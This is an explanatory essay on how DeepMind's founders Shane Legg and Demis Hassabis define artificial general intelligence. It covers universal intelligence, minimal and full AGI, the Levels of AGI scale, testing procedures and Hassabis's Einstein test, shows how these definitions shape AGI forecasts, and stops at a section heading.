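# How DeepMind's founders define AGI, and what their definitions do to their forecasts

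## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI with broadly human cognitive ability. People disagree about how much ability that requires and across how wide a range of tasks, and this disagreement directly affects any forecast of when AGI will arrive. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, have for years given dates for AGI that seemed to change less than other people's.

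In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within two weeks, Legg told the *Financial Times* that any such declaration was premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). They disagree partly about what Astra can do and partly about what AGI means, but readers can't tell from these two statements how much of the disagreement is about each.

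### The founders and the term

Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman launched DeepMind in 2010. In a later message to staff announcing the merger of DeepMind and Google's Brain research team into Google DeepMind, Hassabis recalled that many people in 2010 regarded general AI as science fiction. Legg is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. Hassabis ran the laboratory as chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalizing a move away from daily management and toward AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Suleyman is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, a competitor (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). Legg and Hassabis both hold senior posts at a company that sells AI, so neither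 is a disinterested forecaster.

Legg also helped give artificial general intelligence its name. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, traces the term to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same words to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who used them as the title of a book.

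The definition in Goertzel's book is looser than Gubrud's. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. It includes no comparison with human performance, so a system could meet it and still be worse than most adults at most things, whereas Gubrud's wording requires parity with the brain. The two earliest uses of the term therefore had different thresholds, meaning the level and breadth of ability at which a speaker would say that AGI has arrived.

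### Generality and level of performance

Narrow AI does one kind of task, or a few. A chess engine is the standard example. It is narrow because it can do so few things, however well it does them, but people easily confuse range with skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general, though barely articulate. Artificial superintelligence is both general and well above the human level.

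AGI lies somewhere between the early language models and superintelligence, but people who have seen roughly the same models place it at very different points. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges it almost entirely by generality. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, wants a system that learns far more from far less, and does not think a machine that has to train on the whole internet qualifies. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

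Goertzel and the other early enthusiasts distinguished AGI from superintelligence, though they expected one to lead to the other sooner or later because they saw nothing special about the human level. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness. Their forecasts would be later than those of someone who means a competent general assistant.

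In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers presented *Levels of AGI*, a framework for identifying systems that are both highly capable and highly general. It treats intelligence as continuous and measures both qualities against human ability. A speaker can therefore raise the threshold for AGI by adding tasks or by requiring better performance on each task.

### The four parts of a forecast

A usable AGI forecast specifies a threshold, a date, a probability, and a way of deciding whether a system has reached the threshold. Without these, a claim like "AGI is coming soon" is hard to check and even harder to compare with other forecasts.

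Small differences in wording can greatly change which systems count as AGI. In April 2025, Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, as Constantin reported. Their definition appeared in the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that the three direct. A system that fails at many tasks could still meet Google's 2025 definition, while a single lasting gap would rule it out under the later one. Neither definition specifies which humans the system has to match, and matching the median adult is a very different standard from matching the best living physicist.

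A forecast also needs to give a probability for its date. Someone who says "2035" may mean that AGI is as likely to come before that year as after it, that 2035 is the first year in which AGI would not be a surprise, or that AGI is nearly certain by then. The same forecaster could give a different year for each of these meanings, and those years may be decades apart.

Forecasters most easily leave out how to decide whether a system meets their definition of AGI. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition.

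Burnell and colleagues offer something much closer to a test. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. An evaluator would first give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private so that the system cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The evaluator would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result is a profile showing the percentage of those people the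 system outperforms in each faculty.

The paper describes three possible profiles. A system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One that exceeds the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. A forecaster using the protocol would still have to choose a profile as the threshold, and that choice greatly affects the forecast date.

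Testing for AGI also faces practical obstacles. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so a high score may only reflect exposure to the answers. They leave creativity out of their ten faculties because they doubt that anyone can isolate it and judge it objectively, although they do cover some of its ingredients, such as flexible thinking. They want even a system at the 99th percentile to be scrutinized further, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. This is a problem for anyone whose threshold includes rare achievements, because a sample of a few thousand adults is unlikely to include anyone who has founded a new scientific theory.

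### How agreement can produce different dates

An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on these choices. Two researchers, Ada and Ben, agree on every fact about AI progress and on the following projections, which use two of the profiles above as thresholds.

| By the end of | Chance that a system exceeds the median adult on all ten faculties | Chance that a system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten |
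|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% |
| 2031 | 75% | 30% |
| 2034 | 90% | 50% |
| 2040 | 97% | 80% |

Two people can expect the same progress in AI and still forecast different dates for AGI because they define it differently. For example, Ada might define AGI as a system that exceeds the median adult on all ten faculties, while Ben requires it to reach the 99th percentile. Asked for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, Ada might say 2028 and Ben 2034, even though they agree about what each system will be able to do. If a system meets Ada's definition in 2029 but not Ben's, she will say AGI has arrived and he will say it hasn't, though both have the same information about the system.

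Agreement can be just as misleading. If Ada instead names the year by which she is 90% sure her event will have happened, her answer becomes 2034, the same as Ben's. The two forecasts would seem to agree, though Ada is nearly certain of a modest event and Ben is giving even odds on a much larger one.

Ben's forecast does still carry some information about Ada's question. Any system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty has also passed the median on every faculty, so for any year $t$

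$$P(\text{99th percentile by } t) \le P(\text{median by } t).$$

Any machine that meets Ben's threshold also meets Ada's, so the chance Ben gives of reaching his threshold by a given year is the lowest he can consistently give for Ada's. Bach's machine, which would read far less than people do and learn far better, has no such relation to a machine that does most office work after reading everything. Either could come first, so a date for one doesn't limit the date for the other.

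### Fixed dates and rolling windows

Forecasters express dates in two ways. A fixed date names a calendar year. Legg's forecast is of this kind: he gives a 50% chance by 2028 of what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. He was still giving it in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of his *Financial Times* interview. A rolling window gives a distance from the day of speaking, such as "five to ten years". The difference shows when the speaker repeats the forecast:

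$$2020 + (5 \text{ to } 10) = 2025 \text{ to } 2030, \qquad 2026 + (5 \text{ to } 10) = 2031 \text{ to } 2036.$$

Somebody who used the same phrase in both years would have moved the forecast six years later without changing a word.

A rolling window can be as honest as a fixed date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and learns nothing as time passes except that it has not arrived. The forecaster is then correct to keep giving the same number of years, because the expected wait stays the same. A rolling window is a poor forecast, though, from someone who claims to see steady progress toward AGI.

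Repeating a fixed date can conceal a large change of view. On the same simple assumption of an equal chance each year, a 50% chance within ten years is about 7% a year. When only two years remain, the same 50% requires about 29% a year. A forecaster who gives the same date and probability at both times has become far more confident about the near future, and would need evidence of progress to justify it. A stable forecast, meaning one whose implied calendar date or probability changes little between statements, therefore does not show that the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same.

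### Two claims about the founders' dates

Some people find the founders' dates unusually steady, and an obvious explanation is that the two men set a high bar for AGI. Such a bar requires the full range of human cognition, including rare creative achievement, with no glaring weakness. An impressive new model may satisfy somebody who asks only for useful general assistance, but it leaves most of these requirements unmet, so a person who holds to them has less reason to revise the date at every release. If the definition also stays the same, no change in the target can shift the date.

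This first claim, that the high bar explains the stability, requires that the dates were steady and that the definitions were demanding and stayed the same over the same years. But by late November 2026 both founders had moved their forecasts closer. A distant target is also normally harder to date than a near one, so a high bar might just as well go with wide uncertainty and frequent revision.

The second claim is that the same high bar makes the founders' dates impossible to compare with those of other laboratories. Two forecasts can be compared if their thresholds are similar enough or clearly enough ordered. Ada and Ben's case suggests that forecasts can still be compared when one threshold is higher, provided that the higher threshold includes the lower and both speakers give their probabilities. The claim is stronger when the thresholds measure different kinds of thing, or when a speaker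 announces AGI without saying what would count as a failure to reach it.

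## Shane Legg's threshold: the cognitive tasks people typically do

Legg sets the threshold for AGI at the performance of ordinary people. He started from a measure of intelligence that made no reference to people, and the problems he had with it explain much of his current definition.

### A scale with no human mark

Before DeepMind existed, Shane Legg worked with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter on a single scale for anything that might count as intelligent, including dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed definitions from psychologists and computer scientists into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition mathematically.

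An agent, in their framework, is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, by returning an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form. Their measure is

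$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so it is about one in a thousand for an environment with a 10-bit description and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit description. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

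The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has chosen a simple rule over a complicated polynomial that fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next one.

Legg and Hutter then ranked some agents. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation beats Deep Blue, since it can exploit at least some pattern in almost every environment. Programs that remember more of the past or look further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's,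 scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

Legg and Hutter could not say where a human belongs in this ranking. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether a person might score no better than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate a person's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness still said that turning the formula into a practical test was not straightforward.

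Legg and Hutter deliberately left people out of the formula because they wanted an absolute score. An IQ score places a person relative to a population, and they thought this would work badly for machines, whose abilities might differ by many orders of magnitude and would keep changing as technology advanced. As a result, the scale has no "human-level" point until somebody measures people, so a forecaster can't get a date for human-level AI from the formula alone. Even with that point marked, a machine could match the human score with a very different mix of abilities, because the score is a weighted sum in which strength in some environments makes up for failure in others.

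### Why Legg made people the reference point

The formula's scores also depend on the programming language used to measure the shortest program, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the choice of a reference machine. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of the same two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns the full reward in the maze and nothing at cards, and agent B does the reverse. In one language the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game 5, so A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/32. In another language the maze takes 6 bits and the card game 4, so A scores 1/64 and B scores 1/16.

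Legg and Hutter admitted that nobody had an elegant solution to this problem, but they expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

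In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg explained how the free choice of reference machine had led him to human intelligence. He argued that the natural choice is a reference machine that emphasizes environments like ours. We know human intelligence is possible because it exists. It has changed the world profoundly, and machines that matched it could do the cognitive work in the economy. So Legg uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do at least "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do".

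This changes more than the weights. Let $T$ be the set of cognitive tasks that people can typically do, $s(t)$ the system's performance on task $t$, and $h(t)$ typical human performance on it. Legg's definition then amounts to

$$s(t) \ge h(t) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

The old measure added up scores, whereas the new definition sets a minimum on each task, so brilliance at chess can't make up for falling short at something else. Legg has kept the older idea for other purposes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats intelligence as a continuum measured by the universal score, and says there is no need to know the exact score at which AGI begins.

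### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg set out his thresholds in a December 2025 interview with Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The lowest, minimal AGI, is typical human performance across cognitive tasks, the same definition he had given Patel. He said that an AI at this level no longer fails at tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person.

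The AI systems of late 2025 still failed at some cognitive tasks that people typically do. They could converse in about 150 languages and give facts about the suburb of a small New Zealand town where Legg grew up, but they were poor at learning new skills over an extended period and shaky at reasoning about pictures. Legg said they were not so good at allowing for perspective, as a person does when judging whether a red car or a blue car is bigger. They also had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

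Legg puts the threshold here because a lower or higher one would misclassify systems. With a lower threshold, we would call a system AGI even if it couldn't do things we expect of people. With a higher one, we would require it to do things that many people can't, even though we consider those people generally intelligent. When Fry asked him about a different test, turning $100,000 into a million, Legg replied that a lot of people would struggle with it, while a trading program that could do nothing else might pass.

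Legg also separates minimal AGI from its consequences, while some people define AGI by the economic growth or social change they expect from it. He thinks of minimal AGI as a moment in history when machines come to belong in a similar category to humans. He notes that this need not revolutionize the world, because the typical person isn't going to invent the successor to quantum theory. He finds that people whose AGI dates differ from his often use another definition, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

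Legg uses "full AGI" to mean a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new theories in physics or mathematics and creating great symphonies and literature. He distinguishes it from minimal AGI because engineers who can reproduce typical thinking may not yet know everything required for extraordinary thinking. A full AGI would also be broader than any individual, since no one has been able to do the work of both Einstein and Mozart.

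Artificial superintelligence is the level beyond that, far more capable than people in general. Legg told Fry that every definition he had tried had significant problems. Genewein and colleagues offered an informal definition in 2026, under which the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only 2010 technology, so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. In the same paper, "AGI" without a qualifier means roughly median human ability, and a system at expert level in all areas falls between AGI and superintelligence. Legg's full AGI would fall roughly in that range.

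The essay Legg signed in September 2026 defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which could describe either of his thresholds. It might mean every kind of ability at a typical person's level, or everything any human brain has achieved. The ambiguity doesn't affect whether the models of that month qualify, because the essay, as Constantin reported, describes current systems as still failing at some basic tasks, though it says those gaps should close soon. Such systems are not even minimal AGIs, so Legg did not need the higher threshold to call declarations of AGI premature.

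### The Levels of AGI scale

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which classifies AI systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from Level 0, ordinary software such as a calculator, to Level 5.

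Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It also doesn't need a body. A system capable of replacing workers qualifies even if the law or public opinion prevents anyone from using it that way.

They also placed existing definitions of AGI on the scale. The language models of 2023 already met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Suleyman's definition is the money-making test that Fry put to Legg, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

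| Level | Performance on most tasks | Definitions of AGI that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg, Shanahan, Suleyman |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | – |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
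| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | – |

Some of these placements are imprecise. Legg complained to Fry that many people would fail Suleyman's test, so it is odd to place the two definitions on the same level.

A system's rating depends on how it does on most tasks. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI in September 2023 because they judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They placed Deep Blue at Level 4, but as a narrow AI.

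A system that reaches the required standard on 55% of tasks and one that reaches it on 99% both meet a threshold of "most" tasks, although the first would be far less useful as a general worker. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and propose five levels instead.

### Typical people and skilled adults

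Legg's definition of AGI and Competent AGI are different thresholds, although Morris and colleagues say Competent AGI is probably the best match for his definition, and Genewein and colleagues use the two interchangeably.

Legg compares the machine with people in general, and only on things that people can typically do. The scale compares it with adults who already have the skill in question, so that only literate, fluent speakers of English count when the task is writing English. For an everyday skill, this makes almost no difference. For a rare one it makes a great deal. Suppose a share $p$ of adults has some skill, and everyone who has it outperforms everyone who doesn't. A system that matches the median skilled adult then outperforms a share

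$$1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

of all adults. If nearly everyone can do the task, this is about half. If one adult in ten can do it, as might be true of reading an orchestral score, it is 95%. Under Legg's definition the orchestral score would not be on the list at all, because people typically can't read one. Competent AGI can therefore ask for more than minimal AGI does.

The scale can also be less demanding than Legg's definition, because it requires the standard only on most tasks, while his allows no failures on tasks that people typically do. A system could match skilled adults on nine tasks out of ten, fail completely at the tenth, and still be a Competent AGI. Either threshold could therefore come first, unlike the two in the example of Ada and Ben.

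Other researchers compare AI with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues require an upper secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), use a well-educated adult. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects all such comparisons as a basis for theory. It argues that people differ too much in culture, schooling and access to tools for "human-level" to have a fixed meaning, and that human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. That narrowness is a good reason not to treat human ability as the essence of generality, but Legg's threshold doesn't depend on doing so. He chose people because they matter to us. The variation among people is a real difficulty, and a forecaster can deal with it only by specifying which population they mean.

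The comparison population also has to be fixed in time. People become more capable as their tools improve, and Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a human could do anything a superintelligence can by building one first. They avoid this by tying AGI to the median individual among today's humans. Without some such rule, better AI assistants would raise the threshold as machines approached it.

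### How Legg would decide

Legg described much the same procedure to Patel in 2023 and to Fry in 2025 for telling whether a system has reached minimal AGI. Patel asked whether finishing Minecraft or getting full marks on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, would be enough. Legg answered that no one thing would be enough, because the question is about generality.

In the first phase, testers give the system a large suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know typical human performance. If it falls short on any of them, it isn't an AGI. If it passes, a team gets a month or two, perhaps a few, to find something that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may use any method, including looking inside the system. One confirmed failure disqualifies the system. If the team finds nothing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI has arrived.

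The search guards against a weakness of any fixed test, which is that developers can train a system for tasks they know in advance. It is much harder to train for tasks that a hostile team has yet to think of. Legg and Hutter discussed the same problem in 2007, in connection with random numbers. Statisticians can check a sequence for many kinds of pattern, but someone who knows the checks can construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

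Even if testers find no task that a system fails, the system may still fail many. Suppose a system fails one in every thousand of the tasks people typically do, and testers try 3,000 of these tasks at random. The chance that they miss every failure is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but that could still leave a great many failures across everything people do. Skilled testers would do better by looking where AI systems are usually weak. Legg accepts that some undiscovered gap may remain.

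The procedure also makes minimal AGI harder to reach than his argument for the threshold implies. He rejected a higher bar because many people couldn't meet it. But if 99% of adults can do each of 1,000 tasks, and we assume a person's failures are independent, the share who can do all 1,000 is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. The true share would be higher because real failures cluster: someone who can't read will fail many tasks at once. Even so, most people would probably fail a test made up entirely of typical tasks.

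Testers would also need rules that Legg has not spelled out in these interviews. Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system can give wildly different answers to the same question, so testers would have to decide how many failures out of how many attempts count. They would also have to decide what counts as the system under test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software for connecting models to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when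 handed a calculator. Legg also seems to mean the whole system when he says "artificial agent". If so, the higher score is the relevant one, though it would still be only one of the thousands of results he wants.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a system beats experts at mathematics but can't learn on the job. The mathematical ability already exists. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. If such a system worked in an office, it would be excellent on the first day, but after three months it would still have to be told which client dislikes phone calls.

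Under Legg's definition, this system is not a minimal AGI. He gave Fry nearly the same example, saying that nobody expects a new employee to know everything on arrival, but people typically learn the job as they go. The system's place on the Levels scale is less clear. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, which would put the system in the narrow column. But if learning is only one of the many tasks on the list, a system could fail at it and still be Competent at most of them.

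How the system learns would not matter. Legg suggested to Fry that new information might first go into a store resembling human episodic memory, the memory of particular events, and later become part of the underlying model through training. A system that achieved the same result by keeping good notes would also pass if it did the job as well as a person would after three months. Checking this takes time. A suite of short tasks would miss the problem, and a team with only two months can't watch a person or a system learn a job over six months.

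Every full AGI is by definition a minimal AGI, and Legg expects the minimal kind first. But a system may acquire some exceptional abilities, such as a mathematician's, before it has all the ordinary ones. If the last ability it acquired were an ordinary one, such as learning on the job, it could pass both thresholds at the same time. The time between minimal and full AGI depends on which abilities turn out to be hardest to achieve, and we can't work that out from the definitions.

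The opposite case is a system that matches most people at everything people typically do but falls short of nurses, accountants and electricians at their specialized work. Legg would call it a minimal AGI. On the scale he co-wrote, it might be only an Emerging AGI, because the scale compares it with skilled people on specialized tasks, where it does no better than an amateur. Whether it reaches Level 2 depends on how many of the tasks used to test it are specialized, and Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tasks to future benchmarks.

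Such a system probably wouldn't stay unspecialized for long. Most people can learn an occupation, given training and time, so a machine that really matched them could too. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned. Unlike a person, the machine could therefore train as an accountant in one copy and as a nurse in another, and every later copy could start with what both had learned. If the machine never got beyond amateur level however long it trained, it would be failing at something people typically do, and Legg's testers could disqualify it for that.

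## Demis Hassabis's threshold: all human cognition, including inventing new science

Legg would call a machine an AGI if it could do the things people typically do. Demis Hassabis also requires it to do things very few people have ever done.

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika. He gave the same definition in an interview at Davos in January 2026 and added "And I mean all", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

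### The argument from the brain

Hassabis measures AGI against the human mind because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering later invented the scientific method, telescopes, jets and computers. The great artists, scientists and philosophers all had the same kind of brain as everyone else. He concludes that we can't be sure a system is fully general until it can match "the entirety of what we know that brain architecture can do".

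This argument is about how we could be certain that a machine is general. We don't know which properties of the brain make it general, so a machine with most of its abilities might still lack the one that matters, and only a full match would rule that out. But a machine could be general before anyone was sure of it. So a forecaster predicting when AGI will exist could give an earlier date than one predicting when we will be certain it exists, even if both have the same machine in mind.

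Hassabis and Legg start from nearly the same premise, that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible. Every ordinary adult is proof of that, so the premise doesn't by itself favor a high threshold, and Legg settled on typical people. Hassabis sets a higher threshold because he counts Einstein's work as evidence of what ordinary human brain architecture can do. Yet people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did physics, because they first needed writing, mathematics, instruments and one another's results. A machine could match the brain and, like most people, produce no new physics for a long time.

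Hassabis also gives a theoretical reason. He regards the brain as a biological approximation of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. He thinks the brain could therefore, in theory, learn anything that a computer can compute. He accepts that every real system has to specialize to some degree, because none can be the best at every task. In his view, the brain is general because it has the potential to learn almost anything, with the help of the tools it builds. In an interview that CMSWire published, he called learning almost a defining feature of AGI and said that by "general" he means general learning. The comparison with Turing machines adds little to this, since an ordinary laptop approximates one too but lacks the brain's ability to learn in any domain.

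### Whose abilities count as human

"All the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" doesn't specify whose level the machine must reach, and the definition in the essay that Hassabis and Legg signed in September 2026 has the same ambiguity. In music, matching an ordinary person might mean picking up an instrument and making up a tune, while matching the best in history would mean composing something as good as Mozart's work.

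Hassabis measures AGI against the best human minds in history. In Davos he said that AGI would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures, as a new Einstein would, or art like that of Picasso or Mozart, and that solving an equation or a conjecture would not be enough. Because he is comparing the machine with the combined achievements of humanity, his threshold is close to what Legg calls full AGI. It is still lower than superintelligence, which he illustrated, according to heise online, with things no human could do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or connecting directly to weather satellites.

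### Solving, proving, posing and creating

Hassabis thinks that AI has so far mastered only the kinds of intellectual work in which someone else supplies the question.

| Kind of work | Examples | What the thinker starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a set problem | An Olympiad question, the shape of a protein | A question that has an answer, and a way to recognize it |
| Proving a given conjecture | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A precise statement that may turn out to be false |
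| Posing a worthwhile conjecture | The Riemann hypothesis itself | A field of knowledge |
| Creating a theory or a game | General relativity, Go | Sometimes only a sense that something is missing |

DeepMind's best-known successes were on problems that people had already posed. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures to predict the shapes of others, although an average protein could fold in roughly $10^{300}$ ways. Hassabis told Manyika that today's AI suits problems with three features: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the structure of that space, and a clear objective to maximize or minimize. Posing a good conjecture has no such objective, because nobody can score a question by how much mathematics it will lead to. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. He expected human experts to keep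 supplying the conjectures for the next decade or so, which by his own definition would put AGI at least that far away.

He makes the same distinction with games. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that seemed to lie outside human strategy. The move was original, but people had set the game's rules and objective long before. Hassabis asks whether an AI system could invent a game as elegant as Go. Researchers could test part of this automatically, by having programs play a new game and measuring how much a player gains from study. Whether the game is elegant would still depend on whether people found it worth spending years on.

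Proving a conjecture can be harder than posing it, as Hassabis's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, shows. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann posed it in passing in 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann as saying that he put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts", because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. Mathematicians then failed to prove it for 167 years. Anyone can write down an unproved statement about numbers, but it is hard to choose one that matters, and it may take decades to find out whether it does.

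### The Einstein test

Hassabis's best-known example of creating a theory is a thought experiment he calls the Einstein test. In the conversation with Manyika, he suggested training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said current systems clearly could not. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he put the cutoff at 1911, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a feature in *Nature*. *DeepMind CEO* (The Asia Business Daily) and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also give 1911.

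Two other Chinese articles describe a different test. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) gives a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, adds Einstein's other major papers of 1905, including those on the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. 程 dates this version to February, which conflicts with the accounts of the Delhi speech. Hassabis may have used it on another occasion, but his own published words support general relativity as the target, with a cutoff of 1910 or 1911.

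The choice of year determines how much of the answer the system starts with. By 1910 special relativity was five years old, and Einstein had also published the equivalence principle, which says that a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry Einstein would need. In 1911 he used the equivalence principle to calculate how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and got about half the right value. He still had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, and to find the equations that relate the curvature to matter.

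A system with a 1901 cutoff would start from an earlier puzzle. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, but Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism gives light a single fixed speed. Experimenters had looked for an effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. Most physicists tried to explain this within the existing framework, but Einstein resolved it by giving up the assumption that time is the same for everyone. 虎嗅网 published an argument that a language model could not take this step, because it would learn what is reasonable from texts that contain the assumption.

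### What would count as a pass

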